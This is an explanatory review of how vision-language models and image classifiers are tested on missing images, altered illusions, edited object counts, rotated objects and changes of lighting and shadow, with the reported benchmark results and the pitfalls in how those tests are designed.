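Chen and colleagues also sent Qwen2-VL the question without a picture. It still answered "human", even when they moved "human" to the end of the list. When they asked for a free description of 20 plain patches, it described a person every time, typically one standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same description without a picture. The forced choice among five categories therefore cannot be the only cause of the "human" answers.

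Much stronger models also describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 visual questions from 20 fields with the images removed. On average, the models described details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. Adding the kind of instructions that testers often include with benchmark questions raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

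The researchers then gave four models six standard benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Lucky guesses account for part of this. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25%, which is more than a third of a normal accuracy of 70%. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, which luck cannot explain. The model could evidently infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

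Comparing a model's answers with and without the image is a useful but inconclusive check. *Mirage Probes* treats the comparison as only a proxy, because a single answer does not show whether the model used the image. If both answers are "four legs", the model may not have used the image, or the image may have supported the answer the model gives without it. A more decisive test needs images in which the expected answer is wrong.

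### Illusions that are not there

Altered optical illusions can help test whether a model's answer comes from the image. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Descriptions of the figure are common, so a model can learn from text that the lines are equal. Early studies, such as *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), tested whether models perceive illusions as people do. Many of the models in that study could not tell that two identical objects were identical even in a picture without the illusion.

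Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, tested instead whether models report illusions that are absent. He took ten famous illusions and made a similar image of each without the illusion, which he calls an illusion-illusion. His version of the Müller-Lyer figure has lines of obviously different lengths, and his version of the drawing that looks like both a duck and a rabbit is an ordinary duck. He also made simplified controls for nearly all of these images to check that the models could answer the basic question.

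Ullman showed the pictures to eight models in December 2024 and scored each answer 1 if it matched what a person would say and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised the real illusions, but they also reported illusions in most of the twins. When he began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they reported illusions in all or nearly all of the twins. They also reported illusions in some of the controls. The other five, weaker models performed poorly on all three kinds of picture.

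Ullman scored the answers himself and did not test any people. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, instead used fixed answer options and also tested 52 people. They asked separately how each figure looked and how it really was. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of 28 real illusions. On the altered versions of those 21, it was right about the appearance but wrong about the actual figure in 17 cases. Claude 3.5 did the same in 16 of 17 cases, while the most common human answer was always right.

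An error on an altered figure does not prove that the model relied on memory, because the change may be too small for it to detect. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, separated the two causes by making the same change in a matching figure without the parts that create the illusion. Their ratio $R$ divides the loss of accuracy on the illusions by the loss on these matched controls:

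$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy lost on illusions}}{\text{accuracy lost on controls}}$$

GPT-5 fell from 91.72% on the original illusions to 4.45% on the altered ones, a loss of 87.27 points. On the controls it fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, a loss of 44.31 points, so the ratio of the two losses, $R$, is 1.97. The larger loss on the illusions suggests that GPT-5 relied on memory, although the loss on the controls shows that it also had trouble detecting the changes. Claude Opus 4.1 lost about 40 points on both sets, for a ratio of 1.01, so its errors on the altered illusions may come mostly from poor visual perception.

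Average accuracy alone would not have shown this. GPT-5 averaged 48.09% across the original and altered illusions, and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 47.74%. A model that always gave the textbook answer would average about 50%, because the right answer is different in the altered figures.

### Which failures newer models have shed

By 2026, the best models had improved on these tests, but unevenly. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and about anomalies such as a hand with six fingers. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the models, with 69.23%, while people scored 93.30%. It did worst on the anomalies, scoring about 44% compared with 87% for people.

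That overall score is less precise than it looks because it averages two ways of marking the same answers. One searches the text for the chosen letter, and the other uses another model to judge the answer. Gemini 3 Pro scores 64.75% with the first and 73.70% with the second. On illusions of motion, it scores 69.87% or 99.36%, depending on the method. GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.95% on the motion questions without seeing any pictures, probably because it could infer that a still picture does not move. A high score in that category is therefore weak evidence that a model used the picture.

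Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured priors more directly in *Seeing is Believing*. Their test has 4,500 questions about unusual but possible scenes, each with four options. One picture shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114. When asked what the boy had written, most of the leading models answered 114.

Models differ in the answers they give without the picture, so the researchers recorded these answers first for each model. They dropped the questions the model got right without the picture, then counted how often it repeated its earlier answer when given the picture. If 900 questions remain and the model repeats its answer on 234 of them, its prior adherence rate is 26%.

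| Model | Prior adherence rate | Accuracy on the remaining questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% |

GPT-5.5 was wrong on 30.1% of the remaining questions, and 26.0 of those 30.1 points were repeats of its earlier answer. If it had picked among the three wrong options at random, only about 10 points would have been repeats. Most of its errors therefore follow its expectations. In every family of open models that Ma and colleagues tested, the largest model had a much lower rate than the smallest, although they write that the problem does not improve with scale. In the InternVL3.5 family, for example, the rate fell from 51.5% to 30.0%.

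Counting errors show how a prior can make a model report something that isn't in the image. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited pictures of familiar things to give them an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the right number for 96.9% of the normal pictures but only 47.5% of the edited ones, while people scored 97.5% on the edited ones. Across 16 models, 77% of the wrong answers on edited pictures were the usual number for that object. The models made this error much more often when a part had been removed than when one had been added. For instance, they tended to count four legs on a four-legged animal that was missing one.

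The newest results on illusions come from Watanabe's *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026). In October 2026, he tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Each illusion appeared in its usual form, in a reversed form and as a control without the parts that create the effect. Watanabe asked about every drawing in eight ways, ranging from giving the model a false fact about the drawing to telling it the truth.

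These models no longer report illusions in simple comparisons of length or size, which was one of the failures that Ullman found. On controls for the Müller-Lyer figure, all versions of the models answered correctly almost every time. On controls with a real difference of 10%, Sonnet 5.5 chose the larger or lighter side in at least 99% of trials. When Watanabe asked what was physically true of the illusions themselves, Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time.

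However, the last of these results does not rule out an answer from memory. The lines in a Müller-Lyer figure are equal, so the textbook answer and the measured answer are the same. Watanabe used unequal lines only in the controls and did not repeat Ullman's test, which shows the complete famous figure with unequal lines.

Both models still reported effects in some pictures that lacked them. In the Kanizsa figure, three discs with missing wedges make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the wedges outwards, which removes the effect, but the models reported a triangle in at least 90% of trials. They also reported movement or shimmering in altered versions of two motion illusions, and a spiral in a figure without one, at least 94% of the time. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' reasoning included the illusion's name and typical answer before the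 models replied. Recognising the figure seems to have been enough to trigger the usual answer.

### How these tests can mislead

The wording of a question can cause the error that the test is meant to find. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier tests for questions such as "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?", asked about a picture in which the cat is smaller, because the question suggests the usual answer. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes/no questions because models tend to answer "yes". Vo and colleagues used neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five top models of early 2025 identified and counted everything correctly in the normal pictures but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones, so leading questions cannot explain the whole problem.

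Testers should treat questions about how a picture looks separately. When Watanabe told Sonnet 5.5 that two lines were equal and asked which looked longer, it usually named the one that people see as longer. Reversing the figure usually reversed its choice, so its answers depended on the image. A person would give the same answer, so it is not an error. Watanabe's data cannot show whether the model sees the lines as people do or has learned how people describe them. A tester measuring accuracy should ask which line is actually longer.

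An instruction to look carefully can also give a false impression of improvement. Sun and colleagues told models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5 gained 63.97 points on the altered figures but lost 84.30 on the originals, so reporting only the altered figures would have overstated the benefit. The researchers think this suggests the model can see the difference once it stops relying on memory, but a model that merely changed its usual answer from "same" to "different" would show a similar gain and loss.

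A multiple-choice test for false recognition needs an option such as "nothing is there", and that option must sometimes be correct. Hou and colleagues included "Not Sure" in every question but never made it the correct answer, so a model could not score points by abstaining, which is one remedy for false recognition. The order of the options can also affect the answer. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL the category names without a picture, it chose whichever name came last.

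A test without images can also underestimate how much a model relies on its priors. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored markedly lower than when they left the image out without comment. The control should therefore use the same prompt as the main test.

Famous pictures are a further problem because models may have seen both the pictures and the answers in training. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt improved accuracy. New drawings prevent a model from recalling a particular file, but it may still recognise the type of figure, as the Kanizsa controls show. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the picture itself triggers the model's expectation. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted made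 the object harder to recognise and raised accuracy on the edited pictures by 4.3 points on average.

A stricter way to score such tests pairs each familiar picture with an altered version that has a different answer, and gives credit only when the model gets both right. Under this rule, Claude Sonnet 5 scored no higher than 47.5% on counting, despite scoring 96.9% on normal pictures.

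## Testing recognition from unusual viewpoints

An object keeps its name when it is turned over, so the tester already knows the right answer. The tester chooses objects that the recogniser names correctly when they are upright, shows them from other angles and counts the errors.

### How to run the test

Photographing a bus from hundreds of angles, including from below, would be impractical, so most researchers render a 3D model instead. They first render each object upright and discard it if the recogniser misidentifies it, because later errors might have nothing to do with the angle. They then render the remaining objects in many other poses, keeping the distance, lighting and background the same, and plot accuracy against the angle from upright.

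A computer stores a pose as a rotation matrix $R$, a three-by-three grid of numbers. A single turn about some axis leads from upright to any other pose, and the angle of that turn is

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\operatorname{trace}(R) - 1}{2}\right)$$

where the trace is the sum of the three numbers on the grid's diagonal. Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, use this formula to sort photographs by camera angle. For a quarter turn the trace is 1, which gives 90°. Two quarter turns in succession, about axes at right angles to each other, have a trace of 0 and leave the object 120° from upright, not 180°.

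If all orientations are equally likely, only about 18% of them lie within a 90° rotation of upright. Average accuracy over random poses is therefore weak evidence about how well a network recognizes an object that has tipped slightly. A plot of accuracy against rotation angle is more useful.

Recognisers also differ in accuracy before any rotation, so Lilova and colleagues divide each model's scores by its score at 0°. A recogniser that falls from 80% to 60% and one that falls from 60% to 45% both keep 0.75 of their starting accuracy, so by this measure they are equally sensitive to the change of view.

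The angle of rotation only roughly indicates how unfamiliar a view is. Rotating a truck 180 degrees about the vertical axis shows its back, which is a common sight, but rotating it 90 degrees about a horizontal axis can show its underside. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, therefore excluded rotations that produce ordinary views.

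### What rendered objects can and cannot show

Ollikka and colleagues rendered their objects without a background. Any difference in accuracy between the upright and the turned object must therefore come from the turn, and a recogniser cannot guess the object's name from a road or a kitchen behind it. However, the result does not measure how often a recogniser will fail in a real scene, where the surroundings can help or mislead it.

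Backgrounds affect networks differently. When Abbas and Deny turned objects in front of natural backgrounds, the weaker networks did better if the background stayed upright than if it rotated with the object. The best networks did better if the background rotated too, and did best on turned objects with no natural background. Adding a background to a test could therefore raise one network's score and lower another's.

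The artificial look of renders cannot explain large drops in accuracy at unusual angles, because classifiers recognise renders of the same objects well from ordinary angles. As a check, Alcorn and colleagues rendered their objects from ordinary angles, and Inception-v3 named 83.23% of these renders correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. When Ollikka and colleagues tilted their objects by up to 10 degrees, their five classifiers scored between 91.1% and 100%.

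Some views do not contain enough information to identify the object. A jeep seen from below could be almost any car. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) distinguish views that are merely rare from "accidental" ones, in which the camera's position hides the object's three-dimensional shape, as when a painting is viewed edge-on. They tested CLIP on renders of household products and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among its top five predictions. CLIP scored 68.7% on stable views, 42.6% on rare ones and 3.0% on accidental ones.

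These figures are approximate because the researchers sorted the views by grouping CLIP's internal features, and the grouping matched a person's judgement of which views were accidental in only 69% of cases. Tests should also have people name the objects in the same pictures, because if people cannot name an object either, a miss is no evidence of a fault in the recogniser.

### Classifiers up to 2022

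In 2018, Alcorn and colleagues placed 30 objects, mostly vehicles, in random poses and tested Inception-v3 on the pictures. The network correctly classified only 3.09% of the pictures of the typical object. This is the source of the often repeated claim that networks misclassify 97% of poses. Rotation alone did not cause all of those errors. The researchers also varied the object's position and distance from the camera, and most of the correct answers were for objects close to the camera.

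The ImageNet classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.9% and 99.4%, respectively, of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. This overlap is limited evidence of a shared flaw. If those two networks also fail on about 97% of random poses, they would fail on nearly all of these even if their errors were unrelated to Inception-v3's.

Abbas and Deny isolated the effect of rotation better by keeping the distance fixed. They turned 17 objects about one axis at a time, in steps of two degrees, and made 27,540 pictures. They tested 38 networks (37 by Ollikka and colleagues' count) on the views more than 10 degrees from upright. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points lower than for upright objects, and 29.5 points lower on average. EfficientNet-L2, a large Google classifier trained with the Noisy Student method, lost the least accuracy.

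Accuracy fell further, by 24.5 to 78.2 points, when the researchers both turned objects about all three axes and shrank them. For most networks, they could predict the combined result by multiplying the accuracy on turned objects by the accuracy on shrunken ones. A network that recognizes 80% of turned objects and 70% of shrunken ones should recognize 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of objects that are both. This suggests that the very low accuracy in the 2018 test was due in good part to the combination of turning, shifting and shrinking.

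All the networks did worst on objects turned 90 degrees in depth, and somewhat better towards 180 degrees. A likely reason is that an upside-down truck can still show its front, back or sides, while a truck tipped by a quarter turn may show mostly its roof or underside. Tests that only turn objects upside down will therefore miss the worst angles.

EfficientNet-L2's training included randomly rotated and sheared photographs. It was very robust when Abbas and Deny rotated the whole picture, but less so when they rotated the object in depth. Rotating a side view of a truck never reveals its underside, so training on rotated pictures is poor preparation for recognizing objects rotated in depth.

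EfficientNet-L2 also lost accuracy when the object rotated within the image plane, like the hand of a clock, while the background stayed upright. This rotation leaves the same surfaces visible, so hidden surfaces cannot be the whole explanation for the model's errors. The mismatch between the object and its background probably contributed.

Accuracy fell much less on real photographs. Abbas and Deny used frames from videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks trained on very large datasets lost almost no accuracy. Someone walking around a chair rarely sees it from below, so this result is consistent with the others, but it shows that the loss depends heavily on which views the camera captures.

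### People and networks on the same pictures

None of these tests included human participants, so they could not show how many of the errors were avoidable. Ollikka and colleagues tested people, five image classifiers and seven vision-language models on the same pictures.

They took 3D models of 51 objects that EfficientNet-L2 named correctly when upright and rendered each in 180 random rotations. For every object, they kept the upright picture and one rotated picture that EfficientNet-L2 named correctly. For the 45 objects that it misnamed in at least one rotation, they also kept one misnamed picture. This gave 51 + 51 + 45 = 147 pictures.

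Each picture came with two labels, the right one and a wrong one that EfficientNet-L2 had ranked highly. A classifier's answer was whichever of the two it scored higher. The vision-language models that answer in text received the picture and both labels in a prompt.

Twenty-four people took the test. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. After each picture, they saw a mask of flickering coloured squares for half a second, then chose between the two names. Afterwards they saw the same pictures again with no time limit.

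| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
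| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People scored nearly perfectly without a time limit, so the turned pictures contained enough information to choose the right name, and the classifiers' errors were avoidable.

Guessing between two options scores 50% on average, so someone who knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest will score $k + (1-k)/2$. A score of 67.1% therefore corresponds to knowing 34% of the answers, and GPT-4o's 84.8% to knowing 70%. This correction is rough because the wrong names were ones that a network had rated plausible. Claude 3 Opus could also score below 50% because the researchers marked any answer other than the two names as wrong.

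The choice of pictures lowers the networks' scores, as Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge. EfficientNet-L2 had failed on almost half of the turned pictures, although the researchers estimate that it fails on only 14.5% of random poses. The five classifiers scored 80.0% on the turned pictures that EfficientNet-L2 got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. Weighting these scores by how often each kind occurs among random poses gives 0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2, or about 76%, which is a better guess at the classifiers' accuracy on random poses but still far below people's.

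Small differences in the table mean little. There were 96 turned pictures, so each counts for about one percentage point, and the gap between Gemini 1.5 Flash and people could be a single picture. Changing the wording of the prompt changed Gemini's score on the 45 hardest pictures from 95% to 91%, a difference of two pictures.

Gemini may also have trained on images of these objects, because the objects came from Sketchfab, a public website. Its score alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a larger model would solve the problem.

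### What newer models can do

All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier. More recent studies test related skills, and their results are mixed.

Current vision-language models can detect that an object has turned but can't reliably estimate how far. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested 12 of these models, and the strongest detected a rotation between two views almost 100% of the time. But even rough estimates of the rotation's size were only about as accurate as guesses. When asked for an exact angle, every model answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time.

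Models can also recognise something in two orientations, apparently without being able to rotate it mentally. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026), many models could read text both upright and rotated flat. When they saw only the upright version and had to predict how it would read after the rotation, their accuracy was close to zero.

Models have quickly become better at combining several views, but they still often fail. On the real-world task in *MultiView-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 scored 51%, compared with 6% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

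Some models that did badly with turned objects did well on an easier viewpoint test. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) includes a task in which a model sees an object and must pick out the same object from another angle, rather than a different object of the same category seen from the original angle. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well on matching tests of this kind in late 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do well here despite scoring 62.5% on turned objects because the camera moved around the object by less than 90 degrees and the model did not have to name anything.

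The type of training seems to matter for networks that turn images into features for other programs to use. Lilova and colleagues stored labelled features from photographs taken at one angle and used them to outline the same categories of object at angles up to 90 degrees away. They scored the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, with 1 as a perfect score. When the stored photographs covered one angle instead of four, DINOv3's score fell from 0.809 to 0.773, and TIPS's fell from 0.667 to 0.462. For all seven networks, scores fell most steeply with the first small changes of angle. The test measured how well the networks outlined objects, not how well they named them, so the scores do not show which network would be best in a recogniser.

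Anyone who needs to know how a 2026 model names rotated objects will need to test it. The images and code that Ollikka and colleagues published make this easy, but new renders of objects that are not online would give a more trustworthy answer.

### Comparing errors picture by picture

People who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the classifiers. This could mean that classifiers recognize objects the way people do at a glance, in which case both should fail on the same pictures.

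Agreement has to be corrected for accuracy, because two observers who are nearly always right will agree nearly always. Error consistency, also called Cohen's kappa, makes this correction. Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

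and error consistency compares it with the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person is right on 90% of the pictures and a network on 70%. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of the pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the expected agreement is 0.66. If they actually agree on 0.74, kappa is (0.74 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.24. A kappa of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means both observers fail on exactly the same pictures.

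These two observers could never reach a kappa of 1, however. One is right 20 percentage points more often than the other, so they must disagree on at least 20% of the pictures. Their agreement can be at most 0.80, which gives a kappa of 0.41. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that many published comparisons don't account for this limit. A very accurate network can look unlike people simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

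Klein and colleagues show that when two observers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement.

Ollikka and colleagues calculated kappa for the five classifiers and the people who saw each image for 40 milliseconds. The classifiers' errors were clearly more consistent with one another than with people's. The two groups had similar accuracy on turned objects (67.1% and 69.8%), so the limit just described cannot explain the difference.

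The choice of pictures may explain some of this. The researchers had used one network's errors to choose them, so other networks were likely to fail on the same ones. The difference in accuracy between the two sets, 80.0% and 54.2%, would give two classifiers a kappa of about 0.08 even if their errors were otherwise unrelated. People were about equally accurate on both sets. This difference between people and networks is real, but it would have been less visible if the pictures had been chosen at random.

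The measurement is also noisy. Klein and colleagues point out that Ollikka and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. In their own simulations, the 95% interval for a single pair of observers was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, and it would be roughly twice that with 96. The significance test that Ollikka and colleagues used treats 30 pairs of observers as independent, although the pairs come from only five networks and four groups of people.

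Other studies support the main conclusion. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a larger comparison on distorted photographs and found that the gap between people and networks is probably real, but that many differences between networks are not statistically significant. In *LAION-C* (2025), another test with distorted images, the consistency between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found an average kappa of only 0.489 between pairs of people on a visual grouping task, so a network's agreement with people should be compared with a similar figure rather than with 1, which is perfect agreement.

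From looking through examples, Ollikka and colleagues infer that hurried people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on detail. All five classifiers labelled a stretcher "matchstick", possibly because its legs look like matches, but most people given 40 milliseconds got it right. People often mistook a turned jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar outline, while the classifiers were correct. Ollikka and colleagues say that a proper test would have to vary an object's texture and structure separately.

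### Why people need more time

Cutting the viewing time from unlimited to 40 milliseconds lowered people's accuracy by about 8 percentage points for upright objects and 29 for turned ones. This fits Pierre Jolicoeur's 1985 finding that people take longer to name drawings of everyday objects the further the drawings are rotated from upright.

Ollikka and colleagues offer several possible reasons, one of which is that the brain needs time to gather evidence. Coarse and fine details reach the visual areas at different moments, and the signals are noisy, so a longer look provides more reliable evidence.

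The visual system also uses feedback. For roughly the first 80 milliseconds, signals travel mainly in one direction, from the eye through successive visual areas. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, which may help group the parts of an object or fill in what is hidden. Ordinary image classifiers have no such feedback and take the same number of steps for every picture.

People may also move their eyes across the object and combine several glances, with help from brain regions outside the visual system. These processes seem to begin at least 150 milliseconds after the first glance. They might explain why people improved from 88.4% to 98.9% when they had no time limit, but they are too slow to explain most of the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

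The mask is meant to stop the brain from working on a picture after it disappears. Under these conditions, 40 milliseconds was too short for people to recognise many of the turned objects, but 150 milliseconds was enough for most of them. The experiment does not show what the brain does in the extra time. A mask could interrupt feedback, but it could just as easily cut short the gathering of evidence, which the brain may do through feedback.

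The comparison with unlimited time is harder to interpret because other conditions changed too. The unlimited test had no mask, people were seeing the pictures for the second time, and the two possible names were on the screen from the start, so someone who saw "stretcher" next to the picture could look for a stretcher. Ollikka and colleagues expected the earlier glimpse to make a negligible difference, but they did not test people who saw the names first and then had only 150 milliseconds. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds is easier to interpret, since only the duration and the people differed.

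Without a time limit, people took 2 seconds on average to answer, but this included time to read two names and press a key, so recognising the object took less than that. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) makes the same point about another image-naming experiment, in which finding the label and moving the mouse plausibly added about a second.

Longer response times do not prove feedback either. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), the shape comparisons that took people longest were also the ones that a network without feedback could solve only in its later layers. A network can therefore need more processing for difficult views without sending any signals backwards. Feedback may still help a recogniser with rotated objects, but the experiments with people do not establish this.

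## Testing under changed light, and searching for the smallest change that causes an error

A lighting test is harder to design than a viewpoint test because no single number describes a change of light the way an angle describes a rotation. A lamp can dim, change colour or move, and each change affects the image differently.

### Kinds of lighting change

| Change | Effect on the image |
|---|---|
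| Brightness | Multiplies every pixel by about the same factor |
| Colour | Multiplies red, green and blue by different factors |
| Direction | Brightens surfaces that now face the lamp and darkens those that now turn away |
| Cast shadow | Darkens part of another surface, such as a table, where the object blocks the lamp |
| Self-shadow | Darkens part of the object where another part of it blocks the lamp |

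Highlights on glossy objects move when the lamp moves. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a test for robots, changes the light's colour, its direction, the highlights and the cast shadows separately. Tests of object recognition should do the same, because if several of these change at once, testers can't tell which one caused a fall in accuracy.

The easiest lighting test is to darken a photograph, but this poorly imitates the effect of moving a lamp. Suppose a camera sees two faces of a white box, with the lamp on the left. The left face has a brightness of 0.8 and the right face 0.2. Halving the brightness of the photograph gives 0.4 and 0.1, so the left face is still four times as bright as the right. Moving the lamp to the right gives 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying the whole photograph by one number cannot produce this change, because the left face becomes a quarter as bright and the right face four times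 as bright.

Some recognisers are unaffected by darkening. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rescaled every image to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before passing it to their networks. The two faces of the box then become +1 and −1 before and after the darkening. Moving the lamp swaps these values.

Darkening a photograph doesn't imitate a dim room well either. The random variation in a photon count is about the square root of the count, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1% and one that collects 100 varies by about 10%. A photograph taken in dim light is therefore grainier than a darkened copy of a bright one.

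It is better to change the light in the scene itself, as *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) does in a simulator. With real objects, testers can take fewer photographs because the image under two lamps is the sum of the images under each lamp alone. *RoboLight* (2026) uses this property with eight directional lights. Eight photographs, one per light, are enough to calculate the images for all 255 combinations with at least one light on, as long as the tester adds the sensor's raw values.

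### Tests with rendered light

*Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) describes the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset, which contains 272,000 rendered images of 92 everyday objects, such as cups and hammers, in a simulated kitchen. The researchers used 27 lighting environments, ranging from dark to overexposed, some with coloured sunlight or strong shadows. Under each, they varied one other thing at a time: the object's rotation or size, the camera's height or its position around the object, or an obstacle in front.

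They tested five versions each of ConvNext, a convolutional network, and Swin, a vision transformer. Each network came in four sizes, with one size trained on two different datasets. All ten models scored between 81.2% and 86.6% on ImageNet. On the new images, accuracy ranged from 21.1% for the smallest Swin to 43.1% for the largest ConvNext, which had also been trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

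Light is only one reason for the drop, since these averages include small, rotated and hidden objects. The networks also often answered "dining table", which is an ImageNet label and was in the picture. When an answer counted as correct if any of a network's five best guesses was right, accuracy rose to between 41.1% and 67.6%.

To compare networks fairly, Ruiz and colleagues took the objects each network recognised under a reference condition and measured the share it still recognised after a change. They did not report accuracy for each lighting environment, so their results cannot show which kinds of light cause errors. A serious failure in one environment could also go unnoticed, because a network that scored 90% in 26 environments and 10% in the 27th would still average 87%.

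Ruiz and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of light when they compared two ways of showing an object's other sides. When the camera circled the object, the light on the visible side changed too, because many environments had a bright window behind the object. When the object turned in front of a fixed camera, the lighting stayed the same. ConvNext's lead over Swin was larger when the camera moved, which they take as a sign that ConvNext copes better with changes of light. But the background also changed when the camera moved, and that may explain the difference.

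Leinberger's (2026) master's thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, changed the light separately and tested newer networks on 160 rendered images for each kind of light.

| Light | DINOv2-L | DINOv3-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 43.8% | 44.4% | 18.8% |
| Dim | 48.1% | 45.0% | 21.3% |
| Blue | 47.5% | 41.9% | 14.4% |
| Green | 46.9% | 42.5% | 13.1% |
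| Yellow | 46.9% | 40.0% | 15.6% |
| Red | 45.0% | 41.3% | 10.0% |

Coloured light clearly reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, the oldest of the three, which recognised 30 of the 160 objects in natural light and only 16 in red light. DINOv2-L's best and worst results under different lighting differed by seven images, too few to show that light had any effect. Its accuracy varied much more with camera position, by 25.6 percentage points compared with 4.4 for light.

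These results do not show that newer networks can handle every change of light. Leinberger changed the lamp's colour and brightness but not its direction, so the pattern of light and shade on each object stayed largely the same.

### Reasoning about shadows

ShadowBench (October 2026) tests whether vision-language models understand how shadows relate to the direction of light. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) extracted each object's shadow by comparing two real photographs, one with the object and one without it. For each of 458 scenes, they made one picture with the correct shadow, one without a shadow, and one in which they mirrored the object and its shadow but not the background. In the mirrored picture, the shadow usually conflicts with the light in the rest of the scene.

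The models had three tasks. In the reading task, they had to identify which way a visible shadow pointed. In the inference task, they were given the picture without the shadow and had to predict where it would fall. In the validity task, they had to determine whether a shadow was physically consistent with the scene, either by answering yes or no about one picture or by choosing between the correct and mirrored versions.

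The researchers tested 19 open models with 2 to 78 billion parameters, along with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For comparison, three students answered the same questions on 80 scenes per task.

| | Reading, three directions | Inference, three directions | Validity, yes or no | Validity, two pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, average | 61.2% | 35.6% | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B, the best open reader | 86.8% | 42.0% | 51.3% | 50.3% |
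| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 46.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 63.0% |
| People | 93.2% | 85.7% | 92.6% | 90.9% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for each correct answer, so a model gains nothing by always giving the most common one. With the shadow removed, Gemma-4-26B answered "right" for 84% of scenes. It was correct for 93% of scenes where the shadow had fallen to the right, but only 10% where it had fallen to the left and 28% where it had fallen downwards. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 44%, even though it mostly gave the same answer.

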